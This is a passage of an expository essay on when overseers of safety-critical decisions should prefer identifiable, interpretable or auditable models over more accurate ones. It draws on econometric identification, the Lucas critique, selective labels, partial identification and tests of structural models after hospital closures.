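# When Overseers Should Accept Weaker but Identifiable Models for Safety-Critical Decisions

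## What makes a model identifiable, interpretable or auditable?

Many consequential decisions, such as whether to admit a patient or investigate a benefits claim, now rest on the output of a statistical model. An overseer has to approve the model, monitor it in use and overrule it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a regulator, a hospital's safety team or another automated system. It sometimes has to choose between a model that predicts better and a weaker one whose workings it can identify and check. Economists have argued for decades over a similar choice between modelling how people and markets behave and fitting whatever predicts best.

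*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large project that faced this choice in the mid-1990s. The project was set up to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02. The project chose logistic regression.

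The reason was that another system in the study, which produced written rules, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide whom to send home. The team knew several ways to correct the networks' handling of asthma, such as dropping it from the inputs, but they worried more about patterns nobody had spotted. For example, pregnant patients might also have received aggressive care, and a network might then have scored them as low-risk without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

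Being able to read the model solved only part of the problem. The hospitals needed to predict how asthmatics would fare if sent home. This is a counterfactual prediction, meaning one about a policy different from the one observed, and the records held little evidence for it. A doctor could see that the weight had the wrong sign but could not get the right value from the records. Caruana and colleagues describe the fix as making the weight positive, which would treat asthma as raising risk, or setting it to zero, which would treat asthma as having no effect.

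### Identification

A parameter is identified when the available data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population that the data come from. If not, a bigger sample will not help. In the formal definition in *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023), a model assigns to each possible parameter value θ a distribution γ(θ) of observable data, and the model is identified if γ(θ) = γ(θ′) only when θ = θ′. Different values that imply the same distribution are called observationally equivalent.

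Suppose a fire alarm computes a risk score as w₁ × smoke + w₂ × heat, with both readings on a scale from 0 to 1. In every training record, the two readings were equal, and the correct score was the same number. The alarm's score on these records is (w₁ + w₂) × reading, so any weights that sum to one fit perfectly. Then an electrical cabinet overheats, but there is no smoke yet.

| Weights (smoke, heat) | Training case: smoke 0.8, heat 0.8 | Heat 0.8, no smoke | Smoke 0.8, no heat |
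|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2, −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

If the alarm rings at any score above 0.5, only the version with all its weight on heat rings for the cabinet. Since w₁ = 1 − w₂, the score equals smoke + w₂ × (heat − smoke). Two perfectly fitting alarms with heat weights w₂ and w₂′ differ by (w₂ − w₂′) × (heat − smoke), which is zero throughout the training records and grows with the gap between the readings. A test set held back from these records would not reveal the disagreement, because smoke equals heat there too. The disagreement appears only under distribution shift, when a model is used on cases that differ from the data it was fitted on.

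According to *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007), a weighted combination c′β of a linear model's parameters β is identified exactly when c = (X′X)d for some vector d, where X is the matrix of inputs. In the alarm records, both columns of X are the same, so every such c has two equal entries. The records therefore identify the sum w₁ + w₂ but not either weight on its own. The score for a new case is also a weighted combination of the parameters, with the smoke and heat readings as the entries of c, so the records determine the score exactly when the two readings are equal.

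To get further, the engineers can collect records in which the readings differ, for instance by heating a test room without smoke, or they can add an assumption, such as equal weights. Fitting software often adds an assumption without reporting it. A routine that selects the smallest weights will return 0.5 and 0.5, even though the records support other weights equally well. Assuming only that neither weight is negative puts the score for the overheated cabinet between 0 and 0.8. Lewbel calls a parameter "set identified" when the data and assumptions rule out some values but leave more than one. Readings that are almost always equal cause much the same trouble as readings that are always equal, since Dufour and Hsiao find that nearly failing identification has essentially the same practical consequences as failing it.

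### Structural models and flexible predictors

A more powerful model would not fix the alarm. Lewbel points out that even regressions that assume no particular formula usually cannot separate the effects of two inputs when one is an exact function of the other. A neural network trained on the alarm's records would still produce a score for the cabinet, but the training procedure would determine that score because the records could not.

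Flexible predictors, such as neural networks and random forests, are models that analysts fit for accuracy with few prior restrictions on their form. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) contrasts them with the models economists usually use, which come from a small family of rules that already have a meaning. One example is predicting the sure payment a person would accept in place of a lottery that pays zᵢ with probability pᵢ. A standard economic model sets this payment at (Σ pᵢzᵢ^α)^(1/α), where α measures attitude to risk. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, α = 1 gives $50 and α = 0.5 gives $25. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, would instead divide lotteries into regions and average the answers people gave in each, without using any number that represents attitude to risk.

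Economists call a model structural when its parameters describe the process that produces outcomes and are assumed to stay fixed when policy changes. That assumption can be false, as when the lottery formula is applied to people who misjudge probabilities. A structural model's parameters may also be unidentified. In the textbook market example that Lewbel works through, supply depends on price, while demand depends on price and income. When incomes change, the demand curve moves, and the observed prices and quantities trace out the supply curve, revealing its slope. For any given income, the data show essentially one point on the demand curve, so the slope of demand stays unknown, even though both slopes belong to the same structural model.

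### Readable models with more than one reading

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its full decision rule. This is the strictest sense of the term in use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls it simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes it from decomposability, where each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, where people understand the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the same division.

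A model's transparency depends more on its size than on its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If a linear model has 10,000 inputs and none is a linear combination of the others, all its weights are identified under Dufour and Hsiao's condition, but nobody could follow a prediction from start to finish.

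Additive models have the opposite problem. An additive model is a sum of one curve per input, f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so a doctor can look up a patient's age on one graph and blood pressure on the next, and add the values. This is about as readable as an accurate model gets. But *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that the curves need not be unique. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the predictions unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless and can be removed by centring every curve on zero. Ambiguity from related inputs is harder to deal with. If some function h₁(x₁) closely matches another function h₂(x₂) across the data, an analyst can add any multiple of h₁ to the first curve, subtract the same multiple of h₂ from the second, and leave the predictions almost unchanged. The smoke-and-heat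 alarm is an example in which these functions are straight lines.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on artificial data. They computed an outcome from three inputs, x₁, x₅ and x₆, with some random noise added, and made x₅ equal to the square of another input, x₃, plus a little noise. An additive model given the three true inputs had a typical error of 0.528 on new data, and a model given x₃ in place of x₅ had an error of 0.539. Random noise in the outcome would alone produce an error of about 0.5. Someone reading the second model would take x₃ for a direct driver of the outcome, though it does not appear in the outcome's formula. The noise in x₅ would let a large enough sample separate the two models, but they are hard to tell apart in a sample of ordinary size.

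The same effect occurs in real data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, used different algorithms to train additive models on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, to predict who would reoffend. Three of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a spread much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Yet one showed no effect of race while another showed a strong one, and length of stay was irrelevant in one but steeply raised the predicted risk in another. An overseer who read only the model with the flat race curve would have seen no sign of a problem with race, even though that model came from an algorithm that concentrates on a few strong inputs and can absorb the influence of race through inputs correlated with it.

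The set of models that fit the same data about equally well is called the Rashomon set. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) defines it exactly as every model of a given class whose error stays under a set limit. For additive models with a fixed number of parameters and squared error, the set forms an ellipsoid around the best fit. For the alarm, the ellipsoid stretches into an endless strip along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) shows 100 sets of curves from the Rashomon set of one model of deaths in intensive care, with a loss limit 1% above the best. Many followed the same general pattern, but some departed from it. An overseer can put more trust in a feature that all the curves share.

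Parameters may still be identifiable when the Rashomon set is large, because more data may shrink the set, whereas no quantity of the alarm's records would shrink the strip to a point. Some researchers infer from a large Rashomon set that it probably contains a simple and accurate model. Explanations of neural networks also have a non-uniqueness problem.

### Auditable on which question?

A model is auditable if an outside examiner can reliably answer specified questions about it, whether or not anyone can read its whole rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also separates auditability from transparency and explainability, and argues that it depends as much on documentation, logs and traceable data as on the model itself.

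A black box can pass this test on one narrow question and fail it on another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained a separate network as an auditor to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The auditor needed little beyond the outputs, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from them. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large.

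In another test, the developer sometimes passed off the classifier's answer to one input as its answer to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the swap. The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the yes-or-no outputs, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. It improved only with access to the classifier's raw scores and internal layers. A fairness audit that relies on outputs is therefore of little use if the developer can swap them undetected.

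A model can be readable and open to audit and still fail in use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines one such model. The city had built an additive-type model with 15 inputs to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It gave journalists its code and documentation, ran their tests on the confidential records and returned aggregate results. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. In a first trial, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which largely removed that gap, and ran a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more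 often than men. Investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly improved, and the city shelved the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was set too low for real applicants, which would have been easy to correct. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, even though the model was readable and the city cooperated. The audit did let outsiders establish that the model had failed and for whom.

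### What "weaker" can mean

A weaker model usually means one with lower average accuracy. The accuracy gap is the predictive performance an overseer gives up by choosing the interpretable or auditable model over the best one available. In the pneumonia project, the gap was 0.09 of AUC on one dataset and about 0.02 on the other, so a single figure would have been misleading. Averages can also hide larger gaps for some groups. When Chang and colleagues compared two additive models of reoffending, the one that relied on fewer inputs had a loss only 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. The second figure is rough because the data included only 31 Asian defendants.

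A model may instead be weaker in scope. An alarm that gives a score only when smoke and heat agree, and calls a person otherwise, handles fewer cases but loses no accuracy on those it handles. Scope can also favour the simpler model. Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly across many settings can be worth more than one that is highly accurate in a single setting. The relevant measure is transfer error, a model's error when analysts fit it in one setting and test it in another.

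A checkable model may also be slower or more expensive to run. To identify the alarm's two weights, someone has to pay for a test room and wait for the results. The journalists in Amsterdam could not see individual records, and they found that working through the city took a lot of time and some trust. An accuracy score doesn't include the money, time and trust that checking requires, but these may determine whether anyone does it.

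## When does a policy decision need more than accurate prediction?

The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy for a model whose mistakes doctors could correct. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on the decision the model will inform, because some decisions need only a good forecast. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak worked out which decisions need more. Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group then based at the University of Chicago, used the example of a monopolist facing a tax.

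### A monopolist and a tax

The firm is the only seller of its product. To sell q units it has to set the price at p = a − bq, so a higher output means a lower price. Each unit costs c to make, and the government takes a tax of t on each unit. The firm's profit is (a − bq − c − t)q, which is highest when

q = (a − c − t) / (2b).

Suppose a = 100, b = 2 and c = 20, but the government does not know these numbers. It wants to forecast the firm's output and the resulting tax revenue, tq.

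If the tax has been 20 for years and will stay at 20, past records are enough to predict revenue. The firm makes 15 units, so revenue is 300, and any method that forecasts output well will do. Similarly, the firm can try different outputs, record the profit from each and pick the best without learning a, b or c.

Now suppose the tax has varied between 10 and 20, with output falling from 17.5 to 15 units as the tax rose. A flexible predictor fitted to these records can forecast output at a tax of 14 or 18 without any economics. At a tax of 40, the true output would be 10 units and the revenue 400, but a random forest would still forecast about 15 units, and therefore revenue of 600, because it averages the nearest past cases. A straight line fitted to the records would give the right answer, but only because output in this example falls in a straight line, which no one could establish from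 these records for taxes above 20.

If the tax has never varied, we can use theory in place of the missing records. The formula contains the tax only in the sum c + t, so the firm responds to a higher tax exactly as it responds to an equal rise in unit cost. If material prices have changed c in the past, we can predict the firm's response to a tax from its responses to those changes.

A decision about a new kind of tax needs more than a model that accurately predicts output under the old one. Suppose the government switches from a per-unit tax to a sales tax that takes a share s of the price. The firm's best output is then (a − c/(1 − s)) / (2b). A second firm has the same b but a = 180 and c = 100. Under any per-unit tax, the two firms make the same output, because a − c is 80 for both. Under a 50% sales tax, the first makes 15 units and the second closes, because even its highest possible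 price of 180 would leave it with 90 after tax, less than its unit cost of 100. A government that had recorded only per-unit taxes and output could not tell which firm it was dealing with, however many years the records covered. Price records would distinguish the two, because at a per-unit tax of 20 the first firm charges 70 and the second 150.

### Estimating only what the decision needs

To set a per-unit tax, the government needs to know b and the difference a − c, but not a or c separately. Many policy questions require only certain combinations of structural parameters, which are often much easier to identify than the parameters themselves. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) calls this Marschak's maxim. Similarly, the fire alarm's records identified the sum of its two weights, which was enough for any case in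 which smoke and heat were equal.

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, defines identification in general terms. For each model m that an analyst is willing to consider, let h(m) be what can be learned about it from the data and g(m) be what the analyst wants to know. The target g is identified if any two models with the same h also have the same g, even if the models differ in other ways. In the monopolist example, h is output at past tax rates, and the two firms have the same h. They also have the same g if g is output under a new per-unit tax, but not if g is output under a sales tax.

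*Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) uses this idea to forecast the effects of subsidies that nobody has tried. Suppose people choose their working hours according to their wage w and their other assets A, so that hours are φ(w, A). A subsidy that raises all wages by 20% puts a worker on $10 an hour in the position of an unsubsidised worker on $12. An analyst can therefore forecast that worker's hours from the hours of people with similar assets who already earn $12, without estimating how much anyone values leisure.

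The same reasoning can work when the price has never varied. Suppose school is free and the government is considering paying families whose children attend. A family with other income y can spend y if the child attends school, or y + w if the child works for a wage w. A payment of τ for attendance raises the first amount to y + τ and leaves the second unchanged. An unsubsidised family with other income y + τ and a child's wage of w − τ chooses between the same two amounts, so its choice forecasts what the first family would do if paid. Todd and Wolpin checked forecasts of this kind against a randomised trial in Mexico.

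These comparisons depend on assumptions about behaviour. The subsidy must affect people only through the household's budget, so the forecast may fail if people feel ashamed to claim it. People on $12 must not differ from people on $10 in how much they want to work, apart from differences the analyst can measure. There must also be enough people on $12 to compare. But the method does not require a simple formula for φ. Once theory has determined which people to compare, a flexible predictor could estimate φ as accurately as the data permit, so identifying what a decision needs doesn't always mean accepting a cruder model.

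### When people respond to the policy

So far a, b and c have stayed the same when the tax changed. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, challenged this kind of assumption in the large forecasting models that governments used to plan economic policy. The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policies and other outside influences, ε is random noise and θ is a set of parameters fitted to past data. To evaluate a policy, an analyst changed x and ran the model forward with the same θ. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that their expectations depend on the policy. A change in policy therefore changes θ too. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

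One example is a tax credit for buying equipment. The standard estimates of its effect assumed that firms took every tax change to be permanent, although the credit was meant to give a temporary boost. Lucas used rates of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation. At those rates, a firm that buys a $100 machine without the credit and sells it a year later bears a cost of $114 − $85 = $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the purchase price to $90, but it also cuts the resale value to $76.50, because next year's buyers can claim the credit on new machines. The firm saves $2.90. If the credit lapses after a year, the resale value stays at $85 and the firm saves $11.40, almost four times as much.

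Firms that expect the credit to return also invest less while it is off. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of output and employment to be higher when inflation is higher. In his model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot immediately tell whether all prices are rising, so they produce more whenever inflation exceeds what they expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%, and years of data will show output reliably rising with inflation. If the government then holds inflation at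 4%, people come to expect it and the gain in output disappears.

Lucas accepted that the big econometric models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters adjusted them constantly, for instance by lowering an equation's intercept after a run of forecasts that were too high. These adjustments kept the next forecast accurate while the parameters θ drifted, so a good forecasting record was no evidence that a model could be used to compare policies.

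*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) objects that Lucas's inflation example rules out every source of economic disorder except one kind of missing information, so the example's conclusion about inflation follows from a very narrow premise. This objection weakens his model of inflation more than his warning about θ. Lucas thought his remedy would let economists forecast responses to policies that follow a rule people know and understand, but he thought no conceivable model could forecast responses to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

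A model is structural only for some changes. Heckman notes that the term originally meant a relationship that stays the same under a particular class of interventions. A monopolist's demand curve, for example, might stay the same after a new tax but change when a competitor arrives. An overseer who is told that a model is structural therefore needs to ask which interventions are supposed to leave its parameters unchanged.

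### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions do not raise these problems. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both could use data on rain. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and π(D, Y) the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

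dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D).

The value of a decision D has two parts. The first is its value for a given outcome Y. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance otherwise, so estimating this part requires predicting Y. The second is the value of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires a causal estimate, ∂Y/∂D. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so the second part is zero for them. A rain dance takes the same effort whether or not it rains, and any benefit has to come from changing the weather.

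Kleinberg and colleagues give joint replacement as a real example. A new hip or knee involves pain and a long recovery before the patient benefits, so it is a poor choice for someone who is likely to die within months. If the operation has little effect on survival, the doctor needs a good prediction of survival. The pneumonia project was partly a rain dance, despite its resemblance to this problem, because admitting patients to hospital affects whether they survive.

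Algorithms can bring large gains where accurate prediction is enough. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) compared the benefits of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education with their net cost to the government. In each case they calculated an infinite return, meaning benefits at no net cost. They think this justifies more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily immediate expansion. An overseer who insisted on a weaker model in such a case might give up benefits to answer a causal question that is irrelevant to the decision.

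The more accurate model can also be the worse one for a decision. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, describes a firm that wants to know how a price rise would affect its sales. The firm tends to charge more when demand is strong, so a model based on past prices may predict sales well but be misleading about the effect of a price rise. Economists often deal with this by using instrumental variables, a method that relies only on price changes they can trace to something unrelated to demand, such as the cost of the firm's inputs. This discards much of the information that helps to predict sales, so the resulting model may fit them badly, but unlike the more accurate model, it can estimate what a price rise would do.

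Ordinary tests would not reveal this. Analysts test a predictor by comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes in data they held back. Athey notes that this works if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but no test set includes the effect of a price rise as a recorded outcome. She also finds that machine learning adds little to identification, though it helps greatly with estimating complicated relationships once the target is identified.

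### Outcomes nobody observed

Even when a decision requires only prediction, the evaluation of a predictor can be unreliable if earlier human decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, whereas people who take an umbrella still find out whether it rained.

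Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 600 of them, of whom 60 fail to return to court, and jails the other 400. A model trained on those released will predict a 10% failure rate for everyone, and a test on released defendants left out of the training data will confirm it. But the judge may have jailed the 400 because of something not in the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The effect of a policy of releasing more people depends on how those 400 would have behaved if released, which the test does not measure.

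The problem affects much of medicine. Doctors usually order a definitive test only for patients they already suspect of having a disease, and medical researchers have long studied the resulting error as verification bias (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. It applies standard accuracy measures to cases with certain outcomes and asks experts to judge what would have happened in the others. These judgements are informative but imperfect, and if they rest on the same assumptions as the original treatment decisions, they may repeat the same mistakes.

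*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. For example, a welfare office may discover a false application only if someone investigates it.

Evaluation is still possible with selective labels. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce every category of crime while reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They stress that such results depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under different decisions. The algorithm's predictions alone could not provide those estimates.

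### Structure, design or prediction

Economists disagree about which models to trust when a decision needs a causal answer. In 1999, Heckman called the record of structural models "at best, mixed", because economic data had yielded few stable parameters. Many economists turned instead to research design. They look for randomised trials, or policies that happen to resemble them, such as a lottery for school places, and compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended this approach in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010).

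Much of their case is that outsiders can check whether a lottery was fair far more easily than they can check a structural model. Such a model may contain dozens of assumptions about preferences, costs and random shocks, and an outsider can rarely tell which of them produced the answer. Heckman, who favours economic models, concedes that heavy computation makes structural work less transparent and harder to replicate. A structural model can therefore be difficult to audit even when its parameters are identified.

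Michael Keane, who argued for structural models in the same 2010 debate, replied that design-based studies also rest on assumptions and often leave them unstated. Heckman makes the same point about randomised trials. If cautious people refuse to take part, the trial measures the effect only on those who agreed. Anyone who applies the result to the whole population assumes that those who refused would respond the same way.

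The two sides also disagree about how well results from one setting apply to another. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston defended structural models with the example of company mergers. A competition authority has to rule on a merger before it happens, and the firms and products may differ from those in any earlier merger. Past mergers are also a selected sample, since authorities try to block the harmful ones. A structural model can combine estimates of demand and cost to forecast prices after the proposed merger. Angrist and Pischke's best reply is that such forecasts deserve little trust until someone has compared them with the prices that followed real mergers.

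Supporters of research design can also propose a trial of the new policy. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, accepts that demonstration programmes can answer questions about untried policies, but otherwise leaves forecasting their effects to structural models. A trial may be too slow or too dangerous, and people may respond differently to a policy they know is temporary, as firms did in Lucas's tax example. The argument for structural models is therefore strongest when a decision has no close precedent and a realistic trial is impractical.

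In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman disagreed with both camps, arguing that analysts should worry less about specifying how the data arose and judge methods by how accurately they predict new cases. His strongest point against interpretable models was that if a model fits the world badly, its parameters describe the model and not the world. Being able to read the weights of such a model may only give false confidence.

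The fire alarm example is the best answer to Breiman, because accuracy did not distinguish between versions that disagreed about the overheated cabinet. In *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020) judged that machine learning was unlikely to replace human creativity in building models for counterfactual prediction in the foreseeable future. That forecast about who would build the models may soon be out of date, but the limit on what the data can identify applies to both human and machine modellers.

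Breiman's standard is still useful for checking a structural model. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is the economic model's improvement in accuracy over a naive guess divided by the best available predictor's improvement. If the naive guess has an error of 10, the best predictor 6 and the economic model 7, the completeness is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6), or 75%. Economic models come close to 100% in several laboratory settings, such as valuing simple lotteries. An overseer would know from a low score that the model is missing patterns that could be found using the same inputs.

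Charles Manski's criticism applies to all these camps. He argues that policy researchers regularly make exact predictions from assumptions nobody has good reason to believe, and hide the uncertainty from decision-makers. Rust (2013), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, favours structural modelling but accepts much of this criticism. He says he has met modellers who seemed unable to tell their models' predictions from reality. He also mentions a structural study which estimated that working hours respond far more to taxes than data on individuals usually suggest, and concedes that the disagreement may support Manski's scepticism.

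Rust objects that Manski's own method often leads to no useful conclusion. When Manski analysed how taxes affect work using only the basic theory of choice, he could not establish whether higher taxes make people work more or less. Officials have to set a tax rate anyway. Rust would rather make the assumptions that a useful answer requires, state them openly and show how the answer changes with them. Manski's best reply is that an official who knows the data cannot settle the question can decide more sensibly than one who has an exact but unfounded number.

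### Reporting a range

Manski advocates a method called partial identification. An analyst starts with the weakest assumptions, reports every answer consistent with them and the data, and then adds assumptions one at a time to show how much each narrows the range.

In the bail example, 60 of the 600 released defendants missed court, and nobody knows how many of the 400 jailed defendants would have. If a fraction r of the jailed defendants would have missed court, the share of defendants missing court if everyone were released would be (60 + 400r)/1,000.

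| Assumption about the 400 jailed defendants | Possible failure rate if all 1,000 are released |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| At least as likely to miss court as those released | 10% to 46% |
| At least as likely, but no more than three times as likely | 10% to 18% |
| Exactly as likely | 10% |

The last row is the answer an ordinary predictor produces, with the assumption left unstated. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for justifying a single answer like this. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, release must be unrelated to how they would behave, and every kind of defendant must have a real chance of release. A judge who acts on information missing from the records can violate the first condition, and then it may be possible to give only a range of answers.

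How narrow the range needs to be depends on the decision. If a court would accept a failure rate of up to 25%, the third row is enough to approve the policy, and a more precise figure would not change that decision. The first two rows do not show whether the policy meets that limit. Ten times as many records from the same judge would not settle this, because the same share of outcomes would be missing.

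A different source of data might settle the question. Suppose the court assigns cases at random and a more lenient judge releases 900 out of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 108 miss court. Even if nothing is known about the other 100, the share of the whole group who would miss court if released is between 10.8% and 20.8%, ignoring sampling error. That whole range is below a threshold of 25%, so the question is settled without any assumption about why either judge jailed anyone. In this case, Angrist and Pischke's kind of evidence resolves Rust's complaint about wide ranges.

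The range may still include the threshold after the overseer has used all the reasonable assumptions and available data. The overseer can then pay to observe more outcomes or use a decision rule such as minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out ranges for the average loss in a model's worst cases, where a few missing outcomes can matter a lot. It then ranks groups of cases by how much uncertainty observing their outcomes would remove per unit of cost, so an overseer with a limited budget knows which to follow up first.

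## Do structural models predict better after conditions change?

A structural model is supposed to stay accurate when conditions change. Analysts can test this by making forecasts from earlier data only and comparing them with what happened after a real change. Economists have done this with data from tornadoes, a trial of cash payments to Mexican families and a phone-app experiment in Nairobi. Flexible predictors often did at least as well as structural models on average. Structural models had their clearest advantage in cases that the earlier data covered poorly, provided their assumptions were right.

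### Hospitals closed by disasters

When two hospitals plan to merge, a competition authority needs to know how many of one hospital's patients would go to the other if it were unavailable. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, tested models of hospital choice on six US hospitals closed by an earthquake near Los Angeles, tornadoes in Georgia and Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy in New York. These disasters left most of the surrounding areas fairly undamaged. The researchers fitted each model to admissions before the disaster, then counted how often later patients chose the hospital that the model rated most likely.

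Their structural model was a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. It assumes that a patient chooses the hospital with the highest value of

quality of the hospital − cost of travelling there + random taste.

Quality and travel cost can depend on the patient's age, illness and other characteristics. When a hospital closes, the analyst removes it from the list and leaves the parameters unchanged. Most of the machine-learning methods instead sorted patients into groups by zip code, diagnosis, age and similar details, and recorded the share of each group that went to each hospital. After a closure, the researchers divided the closed hospital's share of each group among the remaining hospitals in proportion to their shares.

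The logit correctly predicted 40% of choices, compared with 29% for the naive prediction that everyone would go to the area's most popular hospital. A random forest reached 46%, as did gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that later trees correct earlier errors. One of these two models predicted best after every closure. An ordinary test on held-back admissions from before the disasters would have ranked the models similarly.

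But many people in these averages would never have used the closed hospital, so the disaster barely affected their choice. Among groups that had sent less than 10% of their patients to the closed hospital, the forest got 24% more choices right than the logit. Among groups that had sent more than 30%, its advantage was 12%, and among people who had already been patients at the closed hospital, it was 6% to 7%. Sumter Regional, the hospital in Georgia, had treated half of local patients. For patients who were at least 50% likely to have gone there, every machine-learning method did worse than the logit, the forest by 1% and gradient boosting by 4% to 5%.

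This reversal is small and comes from a single hospital. The researchers also found supporting evidence when they calculated the best weighted average of all the models' predictions. For Sumter, the logit's weight was 11% when they chose the weights using patients from before the tornado, and about 50% using patients from after it.

One possible reason is that the forest had too little data. If 18 of the 20 patients in a group went to the hospital that closed, the forest has only the other two from which to predict where those 18 would go. Larger groups should then have helped, but a forest with larger groups did no better, even for the most affected patients. Raval and colleagues concluded that the logit's assumption about travel time becomes more valuable when the available choices change a lot. However, they gave the forest zip codes but not travel times, so part of the logit's advantage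 may have come from having that extra information.

A simpler method, a single decision tree, failed completely for 538 cases at Sumter. It gave them a 100% chance of going to the closed hospital, which left no other hospitals' shares to scale up, so the researchers had to substitute local averages.

The disasters may also have changed who went to hospital, since admissions fell by 6% to 14%, but the main results were similar for heart and pregnancy patients, who cannot easily postpone treatment. For a large change, such as a merger, Raval and colleagues recommend an econometric model, alone or alongside machine learning.

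### New people and new questions

The patients near Sumter had lost an option but were otherwise much the same people. A model may instead be applied to different people, or to the same kind of people in situations its data don't cover. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared these two kinds of change using models that predict the sure payment a person would accept in place of a lottery. They fitted the models on some groups of experimental subjects and tested them on others.

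A model's raw transfer error is its average error on the new group. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the researchers also define a normalised version:

normalised transfer error = error on the new group after fitting elsewhere / lowest error any of the compared models achieves when fitted to the new group.

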